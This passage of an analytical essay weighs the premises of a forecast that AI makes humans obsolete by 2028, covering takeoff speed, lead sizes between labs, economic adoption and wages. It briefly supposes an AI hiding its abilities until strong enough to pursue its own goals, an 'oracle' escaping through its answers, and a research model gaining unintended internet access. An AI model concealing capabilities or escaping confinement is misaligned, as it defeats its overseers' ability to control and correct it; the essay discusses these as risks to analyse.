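Christiano argues that somebody normally builds a slightly worse version of a technology first, and that it has nearly as much effect. If AI follows this pattern, weaker systems would transform the world before superintelligence arrived, and the leader's rivals would have systems almost as good. He accepts that nuclear weapons are a big exception. Despite his argument, he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano*.

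*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* explains when technologies improve gradually and when they arrive suddenly. Guns improved gradually. The fifteenth-century arquebus did more damage than a crossbow and was easier to use, but it was slower and much less accurate. Muskets and rifles came later. Powered flight arrived suddenly, largely because so few people were working on it that two brothers could make several breakthroughs in a row. Nuclear weapons arrived suddenly because the physics of a fission chain reaction requires many breakthroughs together, however much a government spends.

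AI is no longer a neglected field, with four companies planning to spend as much as $740 billion this year, so a sudden leap would have to resemble the nuclear case. Yudkowsky compares self-improvement to a chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones on average and grows if each leads to 1.001. At 1.001, the reaction takes about 700 rounds to double, so its speed depends on how long each round takes. Neutrons complete a round in a fraction of a second, but if a round of AI development takes three months, doubling would take more than 170 years. At that pace, a self-improving AI would have to pass the threshold by a wide margin to take off within two years.

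In 2008 Yudkowsky also argued that self-improvement should either fizzle out or explode, because anything gentler would require an exact balance, which he called the "soft takeoff keyhole". The estimates of r, the returns to research, suggest that the balance need not be so exact. Their central values run from 0.83 to 1.89, and over two years the outcome changes only gradually as r passes through 1.

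Christiano responds to the chain-reaction argument by saying that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. Anthropic's experience fits this, since METR attributes much of the company's faster progress to AI even though people still direct the research.

### What language models have shown

Language models provide evidence on several of these claims, and neither side was entirely right. Hanson said that an AI would have to inherit much of what humanity already knows, while Yudkowsky expected a well-designed mind to need far less data than a human does. Models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, as Hanson's view suggests. But Hanson also called the idea of reaching human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right design "pure fantasy". He had more respect for Cyc, a collection of common-sense facts that people entered by hand, but feeding raw text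 into a general design has worked far better.

The idea that a small team in a basement could overtake everyone else has held up badly. Hanson pointed out in 2011 that most successes in AI had come when hardware became cheap enough to give old methods more computing power, and much of the progress since then has come from larger training runs. A leading model now needs more chips than any small team could afford. However, the field is led by a handful of companies rather than the broad community of builders Hanson had in mind.

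Yudkowsky compared AI projects to species, which don't exchange genes, but the comparison only partly fits today's companies. A developer can't directly copy what a rival's model has learned into its own unless the rival publishes the model. However, companies use similar basic designs, read the same papers, hire each other's staff, and can train their models on other models' answers.

Christiano's prediction of gradual progress has held up well so far. In 2021 he expected coding assistants to start out poor, improve gradually, and speed up programming a great deal before any takeoff. This is roughly what happened. METR has also found that the length of tasks models can complete is rising fairly smoothly, though the rise has become faster.

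Yudkowsky points instead to GPT-3, which gained many abilities at once when OpenAI made it about a hundred times larger than GPT-2, and to DeepMind's sudden advances in Go and in predicting protein shapes. On Go, Christiano replies that progress comes more easily where people have spent little before. That would also make such leaps less likely in general AI, where companies now spend heavily. At Anthropic, a single jump with the Mythos models followed by steady, faster progress fits the data quite well, so moderate jumps may still happen. But no language model has gone from roughly human ability to far beyond it in one step across all kinds of work. A smooth record so far still doesn't rule out a threshold that nobody has reached yet.

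### Smooth progress that is too fast to answer

In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that his argument about the danger of AI would still hold if the takeoff lasted two years instead of happening suddenly. Hanson replied that if outsiders could see the AI after one year, they would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a secret for two years may be difficult but is "hardly unheard-of".

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* gives an example of how steady progress can look sudden. Suppose an AI's IQ triples every year, but people can measure it only vaguely. In the year it rises from 5 to 15, a minor journal reports a better score on some benchmark. In the year it rises from 66 to 200, everything in society changes.

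If progress also accelerates, most of the change comes at the end, even though the curve has no jumps. With r = 1.5 and a first doubling that takes six months, software efficiency grows about 18-fold in the first 18 months and another tenfold in the next six. A government that took the problem seriously in month 18 would have half a year to pass a law, set up an agency to enforce it and persuade other countries to do the same.

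People outside the company might also not see all that was happening. Yudkowsky expects regulation to keep many useful systems off the market, so the economy could look normal until very late. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano*, he has said in earnest that AI could wipe people out before the general public can buy self-driving cars. An AI with its own goals could also hide its abilities until it was strong enough to pursue those goals.

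Even Christiano's slow takeoff is quick by most people's standards. He expects world output to double over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. A doubling now takes about 25 years. *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* compares the main positions in a table and gives Daniel Kokotajlo one row, although he has several scenarios in mind.

| | Does the world change greatly first? | Is there an intelligence explosion? | Does one project suddenly have much better AI than everyone else? | Can one project come to dominate? |
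|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Kokotajlo | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Christiano | yes | yes | no | no |
| Hanson | yes | probably not | no | no |

Kokotajlo's row matters most for the fourth premise because, on this view, one project can turn a small lead into a decisive one even though progress has no sudden break.

### How large the leads are now

The two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, are close. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), from the independent tester Artificial Analysis, ranks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra just behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The two models roughly tie on Epoch AI's benchmark index. Fable's lead is larger on everyday research work. Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reports that Astra averaged 65% of the standard Epoch expects of its staff,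 17 points below Fable. Artificial Analysis gave Meta's Muse Wonder 44 points, against 65 for Fable, though it had not scored the stronger Full version of Muse Wonder.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are some months behind the best closed ones, and the strongest of them are Chinese. Amazon released an American one, Ergo, on December 1. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (December 2026), Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85% at ten times the cost. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests.

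It is harder to say how far unreleased models are ahead of released ones, because developers choose what to disclose. The leading laboratories have stronger models than those they sell. In early November a startup called Physical Superintelligence used a non-public Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about quantum computers, as The Quantum Insider reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (November 2026). The proof is evidence that the model is highly capable, and also that some people outside Anthropic could already use it. Scores on Anthropic's internal index rise by about 29 points a year, so holding a model back for three months would put the company's staff about seven points ahead of its customers.

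A lead of a few months is far smaller than the one in the "god in a box" scenario, but it could grow. Suppose two companies follow the same path of self-improvement, but one starts three or six months earlier, and the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months. The table shows how many times more efficient the leader's software is than the other company's two years after the leader starts.

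| r | Three-month lead | Six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4 times | 10 times |
| 1 | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 0.7 | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |

A six-month lead gives the first company a twofold advantage at the moment the second company starts. That advantage then grows to tenfold if r is 1.5, stays twofold if r is 1, and shrinks if r is lower. So the fourth premise depends partly on the second, that each advance brings the next one sooner. Even a tenfold advantage only lets the leader run ten times as many AI researchers on the same chips, and a rival with ten times the chips could match that number. The leader would need better researchers as well as more of them to leave everyone else far behind.

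The table also assumes that the second company learns nothing from the first. In 2008 Hanson listed conditions that let the best competitor widen its lead, and AI now meets several of them. Competitors differ greatly in resources, and a company with the best model earns more money, buys more chips and can use the model to develop its successor. Other items on his list, such as information leaks and shared standards, narrow the gap between companies.

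In ordinary markets, a small advantage doesn't usually grow into dominance. During the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky raised Carl Shulman's argument that if one company could run computer copies of human brains 10% faster than its competitors, every customer would buy from it. Yudkowsky then conceded that this would not happen in practice, because markets are inefficient. He cited a study which found that some factories were five times as productive as others, and that the worst still took ten years to go out of business. A delay that long gives rivals time to catch up, but an AI that could do its own research might not need customers in the same way.

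A company could protect its lead by keeping its best model for its own research, so that rivals couldn't test it or train on its answers. But the company would give up revenue that pays for chips, unless investors replaced that money. Anthropic's redactions to METR's report show that it takes leaks to its rivals seriously.

### A system that only answers questions

If one system did get far ahead, its owner might try to confine it. The simplest plan is an "oracle", an AI that can only give a person text answers to questions. Hanson and Yudkowsky mention the idea only in passing, and Yudkowsky notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom views it more favourably than he does.

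An oracle is of little use until somebody acts on its answers. People have to make and take the drug it designs, or run the program it writes. Each answer that people follow is a way for the system to affect the world, which is how Vinge expected his imaginary prisoner to get out. Some answers are fairly safe to use because people can check them without trusting the source, as a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof. Business plans, political advice and the code for a new AI model are much harder to check, and they are also the answers that would give the oracle's owner power.

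Checking also takes time. The system might do the work of 20 million researchers, the number Chan and colleagues estimate one company could already run. If the company had 5,000 people to review the results, each would have to follow the work of 4,000 AI researchers. They could read a small sample and trust the rest, or slow the system to the speed of human reading and lose most of the advantage of having it.

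An AI that does its own research can't be a pure oracle, because it has to write code, run experiments and train its successor. Its developer can still restrict its access to the outside world, but developers already find this difficult with weaker models. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, November 2026).

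A smaller lead also leaves the owner less time for extra checks. A company three months ahead of its nearest rival can spend at most three months on them before the rival catches up, and the rival may be less careful.

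## How fast the economy could absorb a superintelligence

Suppose a company has a superintelligence running in its data centre on the last day of 2027. Power stations still generate as much electricity as they did the day before, hospitals follow the same rules, and factories contain machines bought over the past few decades. The fifth premise is that the system's abilities reach this physical economy quickly. For people to be obsolete by the end of 2028, nearly all of the change has to happen in one year, or in two years on the looser reading of "within two years".

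### From a working model to a changed industry

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect the change to take decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They argue that a technology affects society in separate stages, each with its own speed, and that better models speed up only the first.

In slides also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan uses programming to illustrate the stages. Researchers invented language models, companies built them into products such as code editors, and early adopters used those products to make simple apps. The last stage, adaptation, is the slowest, because firms, laws and habits have to change. Software companies might write a separate program for each customer instead of selling one program to hundreds, and engineers would then spend most of their time finding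 out what each customer wants.

Electricity is the usual precedent. The United States took 40 years to distribute it well, as the economist Tyler Cowen (2026) noted in *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk at Google DeepMind. Factory owners who swapped a steam engine for one big electric motor gained little. The large gains came after they rebuilt their factories so that each machine had its own motor, and few owners were willing to replace a factory that still worked. Cowen thinks powerful AI will spread faster than electricity did, but not in "just a year or two", because people have to rebuild their institutions around it and are slow to do so.

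Narayanan and Kapoor expect the longest delays where mistakes are dangerous or expensive. A hospital, for example, needs evidence that a system is safe, permission to use it, and someone to take responsibility when it fails. Even a simple chatbot can get a company into trouble. A Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a customer who lost money because the airline's chatbot gave wrong information. Narayanan expects such cases to force firms to develop ways of controlling AI before they trust it with anything important.

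None of this depends on how good the latest model is. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), published on their site Normal Tech, Narayanan and Kapoor found it strange that disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 had won readers over to their view. By the same reasoning, an impressive model doesn't refute their view, which should be judged by how quickly people put models to use.

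Unlike electricity, a superintelligence could plan its own installation. It could redesign the factory, write the software that connects it to the old equipment and answer the staff's questions at any hour. Damon Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, therefore expects AI to spread less like cars or trains and more like skilled workers arriving in a country. An employer can give a skilled worker an existing job without rebuilding the firm. That seems right for office work, but licensing, liability and the time it takes to pour concrete would still slow adoption.

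### One year or a few decades

Narayanan and Kokotajlo agreed in Bankless' *AI Debate* (June 2025) that the economy of 2027 would look much like that of 2025. Narayanan expected it to change gradually over the following decades. Kokotajlo expected AI to improve rapidly inside AI companies first and change the wider economy afterwards. He guessed that a fully automated economy would arrive a bit less than a year after superintelligence, and probably by 2030. He meant an economy whose mines, factories and data centres could keep running and growing without human involvement.

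Kokotajlo based the estimate on the Second World War, when American car factories switched to building planes. He then compared the best organisations with ordinary ones, judging that SpaceX gets things done about five times as fast as Boeing. If the best human organisations aren't at the limit of what is possible, superintelligences might be another three to five times as fast. They could then transform the economy in a third to a fifth of the time the wartime conversion took, or 7 to 12 months if that conversion took three years.

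This is a loose estimate, as Kokotajlo acknowledged. SpaceX also buys steel, machine tools and electricity from the same economy as Boeing. One company can move five times as fast as its rival by using suppliers' existing capacity, but a whole economy would have to build the extra capacity first.

Narayanan had a different objection, that speeding up one step of a job doesn't speed up the others. People expected the internet to make knowledge work ten times as productive because anyone could look up a fact without going to the library, but looking up facts was only one step among many. Similarly, a hospital with a surgeon who operates twice as fast doesn't treat twice as many patients, because patients still need beds, nurses and tests. Narayanan also doubts that AI can be far better than people at most tasks. Computers far surpassed people at chess because it rewards raw calculation, but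 most work is more like writing, where people are limited by their knowledge of the world and even a perfect writer can make a text only so persuasive.

Kokotajlo replied that a superintelligence needs to be only slightly better than the best humans at everything. He compared it to a million aliens who land on Earth, outperform the best people in every field and double their numbers every six months. Within a few years, they would outnumber humanity. Narayanan answered that people could choose not to let AI systems multiply and act without supervision.

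By this point the disagreement was mostly about politics. Kokotajlo expects fear of China to make the president give superintelligences land, money and legal authority in special economic zones. Narayanan thinks the public would refuse, but he accepted that things could go very differently if a government suspended civil liberties and reorganised the economy as if for war. His forecast that the change will take decades therefore depends on governments not doing this. Kokotajlo accepted that the change would be much more gradual if the government could resist the lobbying.

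### The slowest task

Economists have a more general version of Narayanan's argument about the hospital. A product depends on many tasks, and doing some of them extremely well can't make up for a "weak link", a task done badly. In 1986, the failure of a rubber seal called an O-ring destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, however well its other parts worked.

Computers show how much weak links can matter. A desktop computer now has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, according to Charles Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). Yet American growth stayed at about 2% a year throughout. Jones writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that computers can now invert matrices almost instantly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

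How strong the effect is depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, here between all the tasks in the economy. A σ of ½ makes the arithmetic simple. Let s be the share of spending that goes to tasks AI can do, X the output of those tasks and R the output of all the others, with both equal to 1 today. Total output Y is then given by

1/Y = s/X + (1 − s)/R.

If AI makes X unlimited, the term s/X falls to zero and Y = R/(1 − s). If the other tasks don't change, R stays at 1 and output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s). Output doubles if AI takes over half the economy and rises tenfold if AI takes over 90%.

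This assumes the displaced workers stay idle. If they all move to the remaining tasks instead, those tasks get 1/(1 − s) times as many workers, and R rises by the same factor. Output then rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s)², which is 4 when s is 50% and 100 when s is 90%. The calculation assumes that people did all the work to begin with, that anyone can do any job equally well and that the remaining tasks need only labour.

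*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses a lower σ of 0.3, which makes weak links more important. In general, the gain is 1/(1 − s) raised to the power σ/(1 − σ) before workers move, and to the power 1/(1 − σ) afterwards.

| Share of the economy that AI makes unlimited | σ = 0.5, before workers move | σ = 0.5, after | σ = 0.3, before workers move | σ = 0.3, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
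| 33% | 1.5 times | 2.3 times | 1.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 1.3 times | 2.7 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times | 7 times | 720 times |

The 33% row roughly matches the share that Jones and Tonetti use for all work that could be done remotely at a computer. If nobody changed jobs, unlimited AI for all of that work would raise output by less than 20% at σ = 0.3. Unlimited software alone would add only about 2% even at σ = 0.5, because software makes up about 2% of the economy.

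Nobody knows the right value of σ, and the results depend heavily on it. *Comment on Barnett 2025* discusses an estimate of how easily remote work can replace in-person work, based on the shift to remote work during the Covid pandemic. If the remote workforce grew a thousandfold, output would rise 300-fold at σ = 10, but only 1.5- to 3-fold at σ = 0.5. A σ of 10 is hard to believe for the economy as a whole, because extra architects, for example, can't do the work of a missing bricklayer.

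For a two-year forecast, the difference between the "before" and "after" columns matters more than the size of σ. Accountants can't become electricians in a month, and new electricians need tools, vans and somewhere to work. In the first year or two after superintelligence, the economy would probably be much closer to the "before" columns. Later it could move towards the "after" columns, where the gains are very large even when weak links strongly limit output.

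Binder's reply to the weak-links argument relies on those later gains. If people still have to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 can move to it, and production can grow 20-fold before it runs short of people. The economists' formula gives the same answer for σ = 0, the strictest case, in which no task can replace another. Automating 95% of tasks then raises output 20-fold once all the freed workers have moved, but not at all before any of them move. So Binder and the economists disagree less about the arithmetic than about how long workers would take to move and how soon machines could do the last tasks too.

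### When no task is left for people

The formula breaks down when s reaches 1, because it then has no slow task to limit output. In reality, output is then proportional to the stock of machines. Since machines can build more machines, growth depends on how quickly that stock can reproduce itself.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), Aghion, Jones and Jones had already found that growth could become explosive if AI did all the work of producing both goods and ideas. But if people always have to do even 5% of tasks, growth eventually falls back to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year. Their examples of such tasks include rewiring a renovated building and looking after a confused patient at night.

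To estimate how soon growth might take off, Jones and Tonetti first looked at the past. Since 1950, machines have improved 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the same kinds of work in American private business. Automation helps mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. If firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, the sector would have lost 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023, even with machines improving as fast as they did.

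Jones and Tonetti then simulated two futures in which automation leads to new ideas, which lead to more automation. In the first, AI continues the historical pattern. Growth in income per person reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be without acceleration. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as those in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2% in 2020, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes become infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

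The historical estimate behind these results is fragile. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when, and they call this a "heroic measurement". If tasks were automated half as fast as ChatGPT's answers indicate, the 3.6-point gap in private business shrinks to 0.1 points.

Even the faster simulation takes decades to explode, and a simplified version of the model shows why. If growth starts at a rate g and Φ (phi) measures the strength of the feedback, with a value above 1 causing an explosion, the time until the explosion is

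1 / ((Φ − 1) · g).

In the faster simulation, Φ is 2.06 and the growth rate g is 4.2%, which puts the explosion about 23 years away. In the full model, weak links lengthen this to almost 40 years. For an explosion within two years at the same Φ, the economy would already have to be growing by 47% a year. Ordinary economic feedback can't raise growth to that rate quickly enough, so something else would have to raise it abruptly first, such as AI and robots that could do nearly every job.

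Many other models produce explosive growth only if machines can easily replace workers from the start. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) drops this requirement. In its model, production generates data, and more data lets machines take over more tasks. More data alone or more machines alone produces only finite growth, but together they reinforce each other and output becomes infinite in finite time. This result depends on the assumption that more data keeps extending the range of tasks machines can do, with no part of the work permanently out of reach.

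*Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) criticises Jones for assuming too late a date for automation. In the version of the fastest scenario it discusses, annual growth reaches 13% by 2040, while Bayesian Investor expects at least 30%. At 30% a year, an economy doubles every 2.6 years, which is faster than any large economy has ever grown but still slow compared with Kokotajlo's one-year transformation.

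Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to weak links. The two groups disagree about weak links because they disagree about technology. Jones and Tonetti simulate machines that improve steadily and take over tasks one by one, not a system that can suddenly do all cognitive work. Binder's *The AI industrial explosion part 1* argues that a forecast of slow growth is really a forecast that full automation won't happen. The fifth premise takes superintelligence as given, so the economists' simulations may rest on the wrong assumptions for assessing it.

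### Machines that build machines

Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, asks how fast an economy could grow if robots and AI did every job using 2017 production methods. This scenario doesn't require superintelligence or any new technology beyond AI that can do human work and robots for it to control.

The calculation uses input-output tables, in which the American government records what each of 402 industries buys from the others. For example, steel mills need electricity, power stations need machines, and machine makers need steel. Binder combines these tables with figures on how much equipment each industry needs and how quickly it wears out, then calculates the fastest rate at which the whole system could reproduce itself if it reinvested all its output. Von Neumann developed the theory behind this method.

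The machine economy could double roughly every year. If factories kept today's working hours, it could grow at a continuous rate of 0.56 a year, doubling in about 15 months. If they ran nearly around the clock, the rate would be 0.79 and the doubling time 10 or 11 months. Today's economy grows far more slowly because it consumes about four fifths of what it produces, and because extra factories are no use without extra workers.

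Robots are a small part of the cost. Binder assumes that a humanoid robot, which contains roughly the same kinds of parts as a car, costs $30,000. If it works day and night and replaces labour worth $30 an hour, it pays for itself in six weeks. Even if robots and the computing power to run them cost ten times as much, the economy would still double in a little over two years at today's working hours.

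Several other constraints would slow the growth without stopping it. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold, and replacing fossil fuels with solar or nuclear power would bring the doubling time closer to two years. If the owners reinvested only half the output, the economy would double every 20 months. Factories also take time to build, though Tesla finished its Shanghai plant in 168 days.

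Computer chips may be a more serious problem. Readers of Part 1 pointed out that the industry is very complex, with long waits for equipment, and that money may not speed it up much. Binder replied that chips make up only a small share of the machines needed, and that less advanced chips would be easier to produce in large numbers. But he acknowledged that he hadn't studied the question in detail and that the tables could hide a shortage inside a larger industry. The tables record how many dollars' worth of electronics a factory buys, but not that only a few machines in the world can make the most advanced chips.

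Another reader asked who would buy all these goods. In the calculation, the demand comes from the machine economy itself, which uses steel to build more factories, but somebody still has to want that expansion. Rival governments in an arms race would have a reason to keep building, but it is less clear why a country at peace would double its steel output every year.

### Starting from today's economy

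The yearly doubling applies to an economy that already consists mostly of machinery, metals and construction, but the American economy produces mostly services and consumer goods. In *The AI industrial explosion part 2*, Binder calculates how long America would take to switch if a planner steered investment perfectly and nobody's living standards fell. He uses energy output as the best single measure of the economy's size, because every industry needs energy.

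| Conditions after full automation | Years until energy output doubles | Years until it quadruples |
|---|---|---|
| Today's working hours | 4.3 | 6.2 |
| Factories run nearly around the clock | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| The same, with half of output saved and a half-year delay in building | 4.3 | 6.6 |

Energy output doesn't double within two years in any of these cases, even when the economy reinvests everything beyond today's consumption. Power stations need a lot of equipment, and energy is already a large industry, so there is little spare capacity to redirect. *The AI industrial explosion part 4* also identifies energy as the tightest bottleneck with current technology. Output of machinery and metals can double within months because America produces little of them compared with what rapid growth would require. The number of robots rises from almost none to about 20 million by the fourth year.

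These results count against the claim about 2028. If full automation became possible at the start of that year, energy output would double in the spring of 2030 at the earliest, and more likely in 2032. A delay of a few years is decisive for a two-year forecast. It matters much less for a forecast about the century, and Binder fairly calls it "a rounding error" compared with the uncertainty about whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050.

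A superintelligence might work faster than Binder calculates, because the calculation assumes that nobody invents anything. Better construction methods or cheaper solar panels would shorten every time in the table. Progress could also be slower, because real investors don't coordinate like a perfect planner, and the first automated factories will have faults that later ones avoid. Governments could also refuse permission. Binder thinks bans would only move the factories elsewhere, since a permissive country would soon be much richer than its neighbours. However, the factories wouldn't be quicker to build in another country.

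AI could also change a lot before economic output doubles. Automating office work takes chips and software, not robots, so AI could take over a large part of it while steel and electricity production were still close to today's levels.

### Years of progress in one year

On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra suggests measuring the change by technological progress as well as economic output. She supposes that sometime in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers who develop batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft, and asks how many years of progress, at the pace of the past two decades, those fields would then make in each calendar year.

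In Cotra's "fast takeoff" scenario, physical technology hardly changes while AI improves itself. The finished superintelligence then needs only months, weeks or days to create technologies that people would have needed centuries to develop. Even in the "slow takeoff" scenario, the world becomes unrecognisable within a few years of AI automating science. This takeoff is slower because AI has to automate the physical work of making chips and machines before the feedback gets strong. Cotra suspects that most sceptics expect AI to speed up research only modestly, or merely to keep it from slowing down.

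Sceptics expect one calendar year to bring a year of progress or a little more, while proponents of the fast view expect a hundred years or more. Williams lists an intermediate rate, a century of progress in a decade, among the typical expectations of people who think superintelligence is near. Kokotajlo's comparison with SpaceX also gives an intermediate rate. If SpaceX works five times as fast as Boeing and superintelligences work three to five times as fast as SpaceX, one year would bring 15 to 25 years of progress at Boeing's pace.

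The right number depends largely on how much of research is physical, because Amdahl's law applies here too. If engineers on a battery project spend half their time thinking and half building and testing cells, AI that does the thinking instantly would let them make two years of progress in one. To make ten years of progress in one, AI would also have to cut the physical work to a tenth of the original project's length. A hundred years of progress would require cutting it to a hundredth. Better simulations could replace many tests, and a good researcher wastes fewer tests. But a battery designed to last ten years may take a long time to test, however clever the designer is. A century of progress across all fields in the first year is therefore hard to believe, though some fields need far less physical testing.

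Cotra points out that many other disagreements depend on this number. A country with a six-month lead in AI can impose its will on everyone else if that lead gives it weapons that are centuries ahead, but not if they are only one year ahead.

### Adoption and growth so far

People disagree even about how fast AI is spreading now. Binder writes that people have taken up generative AI faster than they took up the personal computer or the internet. Narayanan said in 2025 that it was changing people's work much more slowly than many had predicted. Both can be right, because someone who asks a chatbot one question a week counts as a user just as much as a programmer who has handed over nearly all coding to AI.

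Spending is a better measure of how much people rely on AI. By Todd's figures, the leading AI companies' revenue has been growing several-fold a year, which suggests businesses are doing more than experimenting. Narayanan's argument about liability may still hold in hospitals and courts, but programming has changed much faster, partly because programmers can test AI's work before anyone depends on it.

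The capital spending that the four big technology companies plan for this year equals more than 2% of American output, although they spend some of it abroad. Spending on this scale can raise measured growth before AI has made anyone more productive, so a rise in GDP while data centres are being built would be weak evidence for the fifth premise.

Productivity data are harder to interpret. In slides from February 2026, Jones shows that American income per person has grown by 2.0% a year since 1880, and that electricity, computers and the internet didn't speed it up. Such a long average can't reveal a change in the past year or two, but it suggests that the faster of the two simulations has growth speeding up too early, since it starts at 4.2% in 2020. Economists' forecasts of AI's effect over a decade range from less than 0.1 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, in a 2024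 paper by Daron Acemoglu, to 0.7 points, in a reply by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. Even the higher figure would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary good year. Binder objects that Acemoglu's figure essentially assumes AI will stay as it was in 2023, though it has already changed since then.

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted this pattern of fast adoption in a few kinds of work and steady growth overall. Narayanan also expected AI to disrupt schools, art and personal relationships before it disrupted the economy, and Binder reports that cheating with AI is now everywhere at universities. But Kokotajlo also predicted an ordinary-looking economy in 2027, because in his account the factories and robots come after superintelligence. Today's growth figures would therefore look much the same whether transformation was a year or decades away.

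## Whether people would lose their work and their influence

The sixth premise, that people end up with no necessary role in production or decisions, doesn't follow from the other five. AI could be better than people at every task and still leave them plenty of work, because a chip that does one job can't do another at the same time. Economists call this comparative advantage.

Take an economy with two kinds of work, designing products and answering customers' calls.

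| | Designs in an hour | Calls in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| One chip | 60 | 6 |
| One person | 1 | 3 |

The chip is 60 times as good as the person at design and twice as good at calls. If the chip spends half an hour on three calls, it makes 30 fewer designs. The person needs an hour for those calls and could have made only one design in that time. A company with a limited number of chips therefore gains by using them for design and hiring the person to answer the phone, because each hour of the person's work lets the company produce 30 more designs.

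### A job without a living wage

In this example, the price of chips also limits what the person can earn. The company could always put a chip on those three calls, so it will never pay more for an hour of the person's time than half an hour on a chip costs. The limit is $20 if chips rent for $40 an hour, and $2 if they rent for $4. Comparative advantage gives the person something useful to do, but doesn't ensure that the pay covers food and housing.

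Horses are the usual example. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules in the 1910s and about 3 million by 1960. There were still loads that horses could pull, but once their work was worth less than their feed and stabling, farmers stopped replacing them.

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model did equally well for four hundredths of a cent a question. The price falls about 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches a score, and the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

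Suppose AI can do an hour of somebody's work for $30. If that cost falls 13-fold a year, the limit on the person's hourly pay drops to $2.31 after one year and 18 cents after two. At the slower rate of 4.7-fold a year, the limit drops to $1.36 after two years.

Real wages probably wouldn't fall this fast. The benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games, and leave out the cost of failed attempts and of paying people to check the results. In a comment on the article, the economist Nils Lehr pointed out that AI companies sell at a loss, so investors are paying for part of the price cut. Chips could also become more expensive if companies competed to use them for well-paid work.

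A lower wage also matters less if prices fall too. If food, housing and electricity cost a thirteenth of what they do today, $2.31 would buy what $30 buys now. But cheaper mental work doesn't create land, and it can't lower the price of food or electricity much until people build better farms and power stations. Pay for office work could therefore fall a long way over two years while the cost of living hardly changed.

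### When machines can do every task

The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo, who advises Anthropic on economics, studies the long run in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). He assumes that computers can do all valuable work, controlling machines where necessary, and that computing power keeps growing. He calls work a "bottleneck" if the economy can't keep growing without more of it. Food and energy production are likely examples. He calls other work, such as crafts or hospitality, "supplementary".

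In the example of designs and calls, the company would eventually own so many chips that it ran out of people to answer the phone. It would then put chips on the calls as well. Restrepo shows that computers end up doing all kinds of bottleneck work in this way, alongside any people who still do it. If all work is a bottleneck, output is then

Y = A · (Q + H),

where Q is the economy's computing power, H is the computing power needed to replace everyone's work, and A is the output from each unit of computing power. Workers earn A · H in total, so their share of income is H/(Q + H). When computers can do as much work as the whole workforce, that share is half. When they can do 99 times as much, it is 1%. Workers in the second case earn as much as in the first, but total output is 50 times as large and nearly all of it goes to whoever owns the computers.

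People in this economy are obsolete in the sense that production could continue without them. They still have jobs because their work saves employers some computing power, and their pay reflects that saving.

Restrepo also argues that total wages would never fall below their level before AGI. Suppose some workers set up a zone without AI and produced what they had before. In a competitive market, they would earn at least as much outside the zone, because otherwise the economy could increase its output by moving them into it. Restrepo acknowledges that this argument fails if production also needs scarce land or energy, because the zone would compete with AI companies for them. AI might increase the supply of both in the long run. But nearly everything physical, including factories, is scarce over two years, so the argument gives little reason to expect wages to hold up before the end of 2028.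 It also applies only to total wages, which can rise while some workers lose heavily.

How suddenly workers lose income depends on what holds automation back. If computing power is scarce, firms automate a little at a time and wages change smoothly, but if the necessary software doesn't exist yet, wages can change abruptly when it arrives. An accountant might move from bookkeeping to tax returns and then to advising clients as AI learns each task. Once AI can also advise clients, the accountant has no task left to move to, and pay drops at once to the cost of the computing power that can do the same work. A sudden takeoff in software would probably look more like this abrupt drop.

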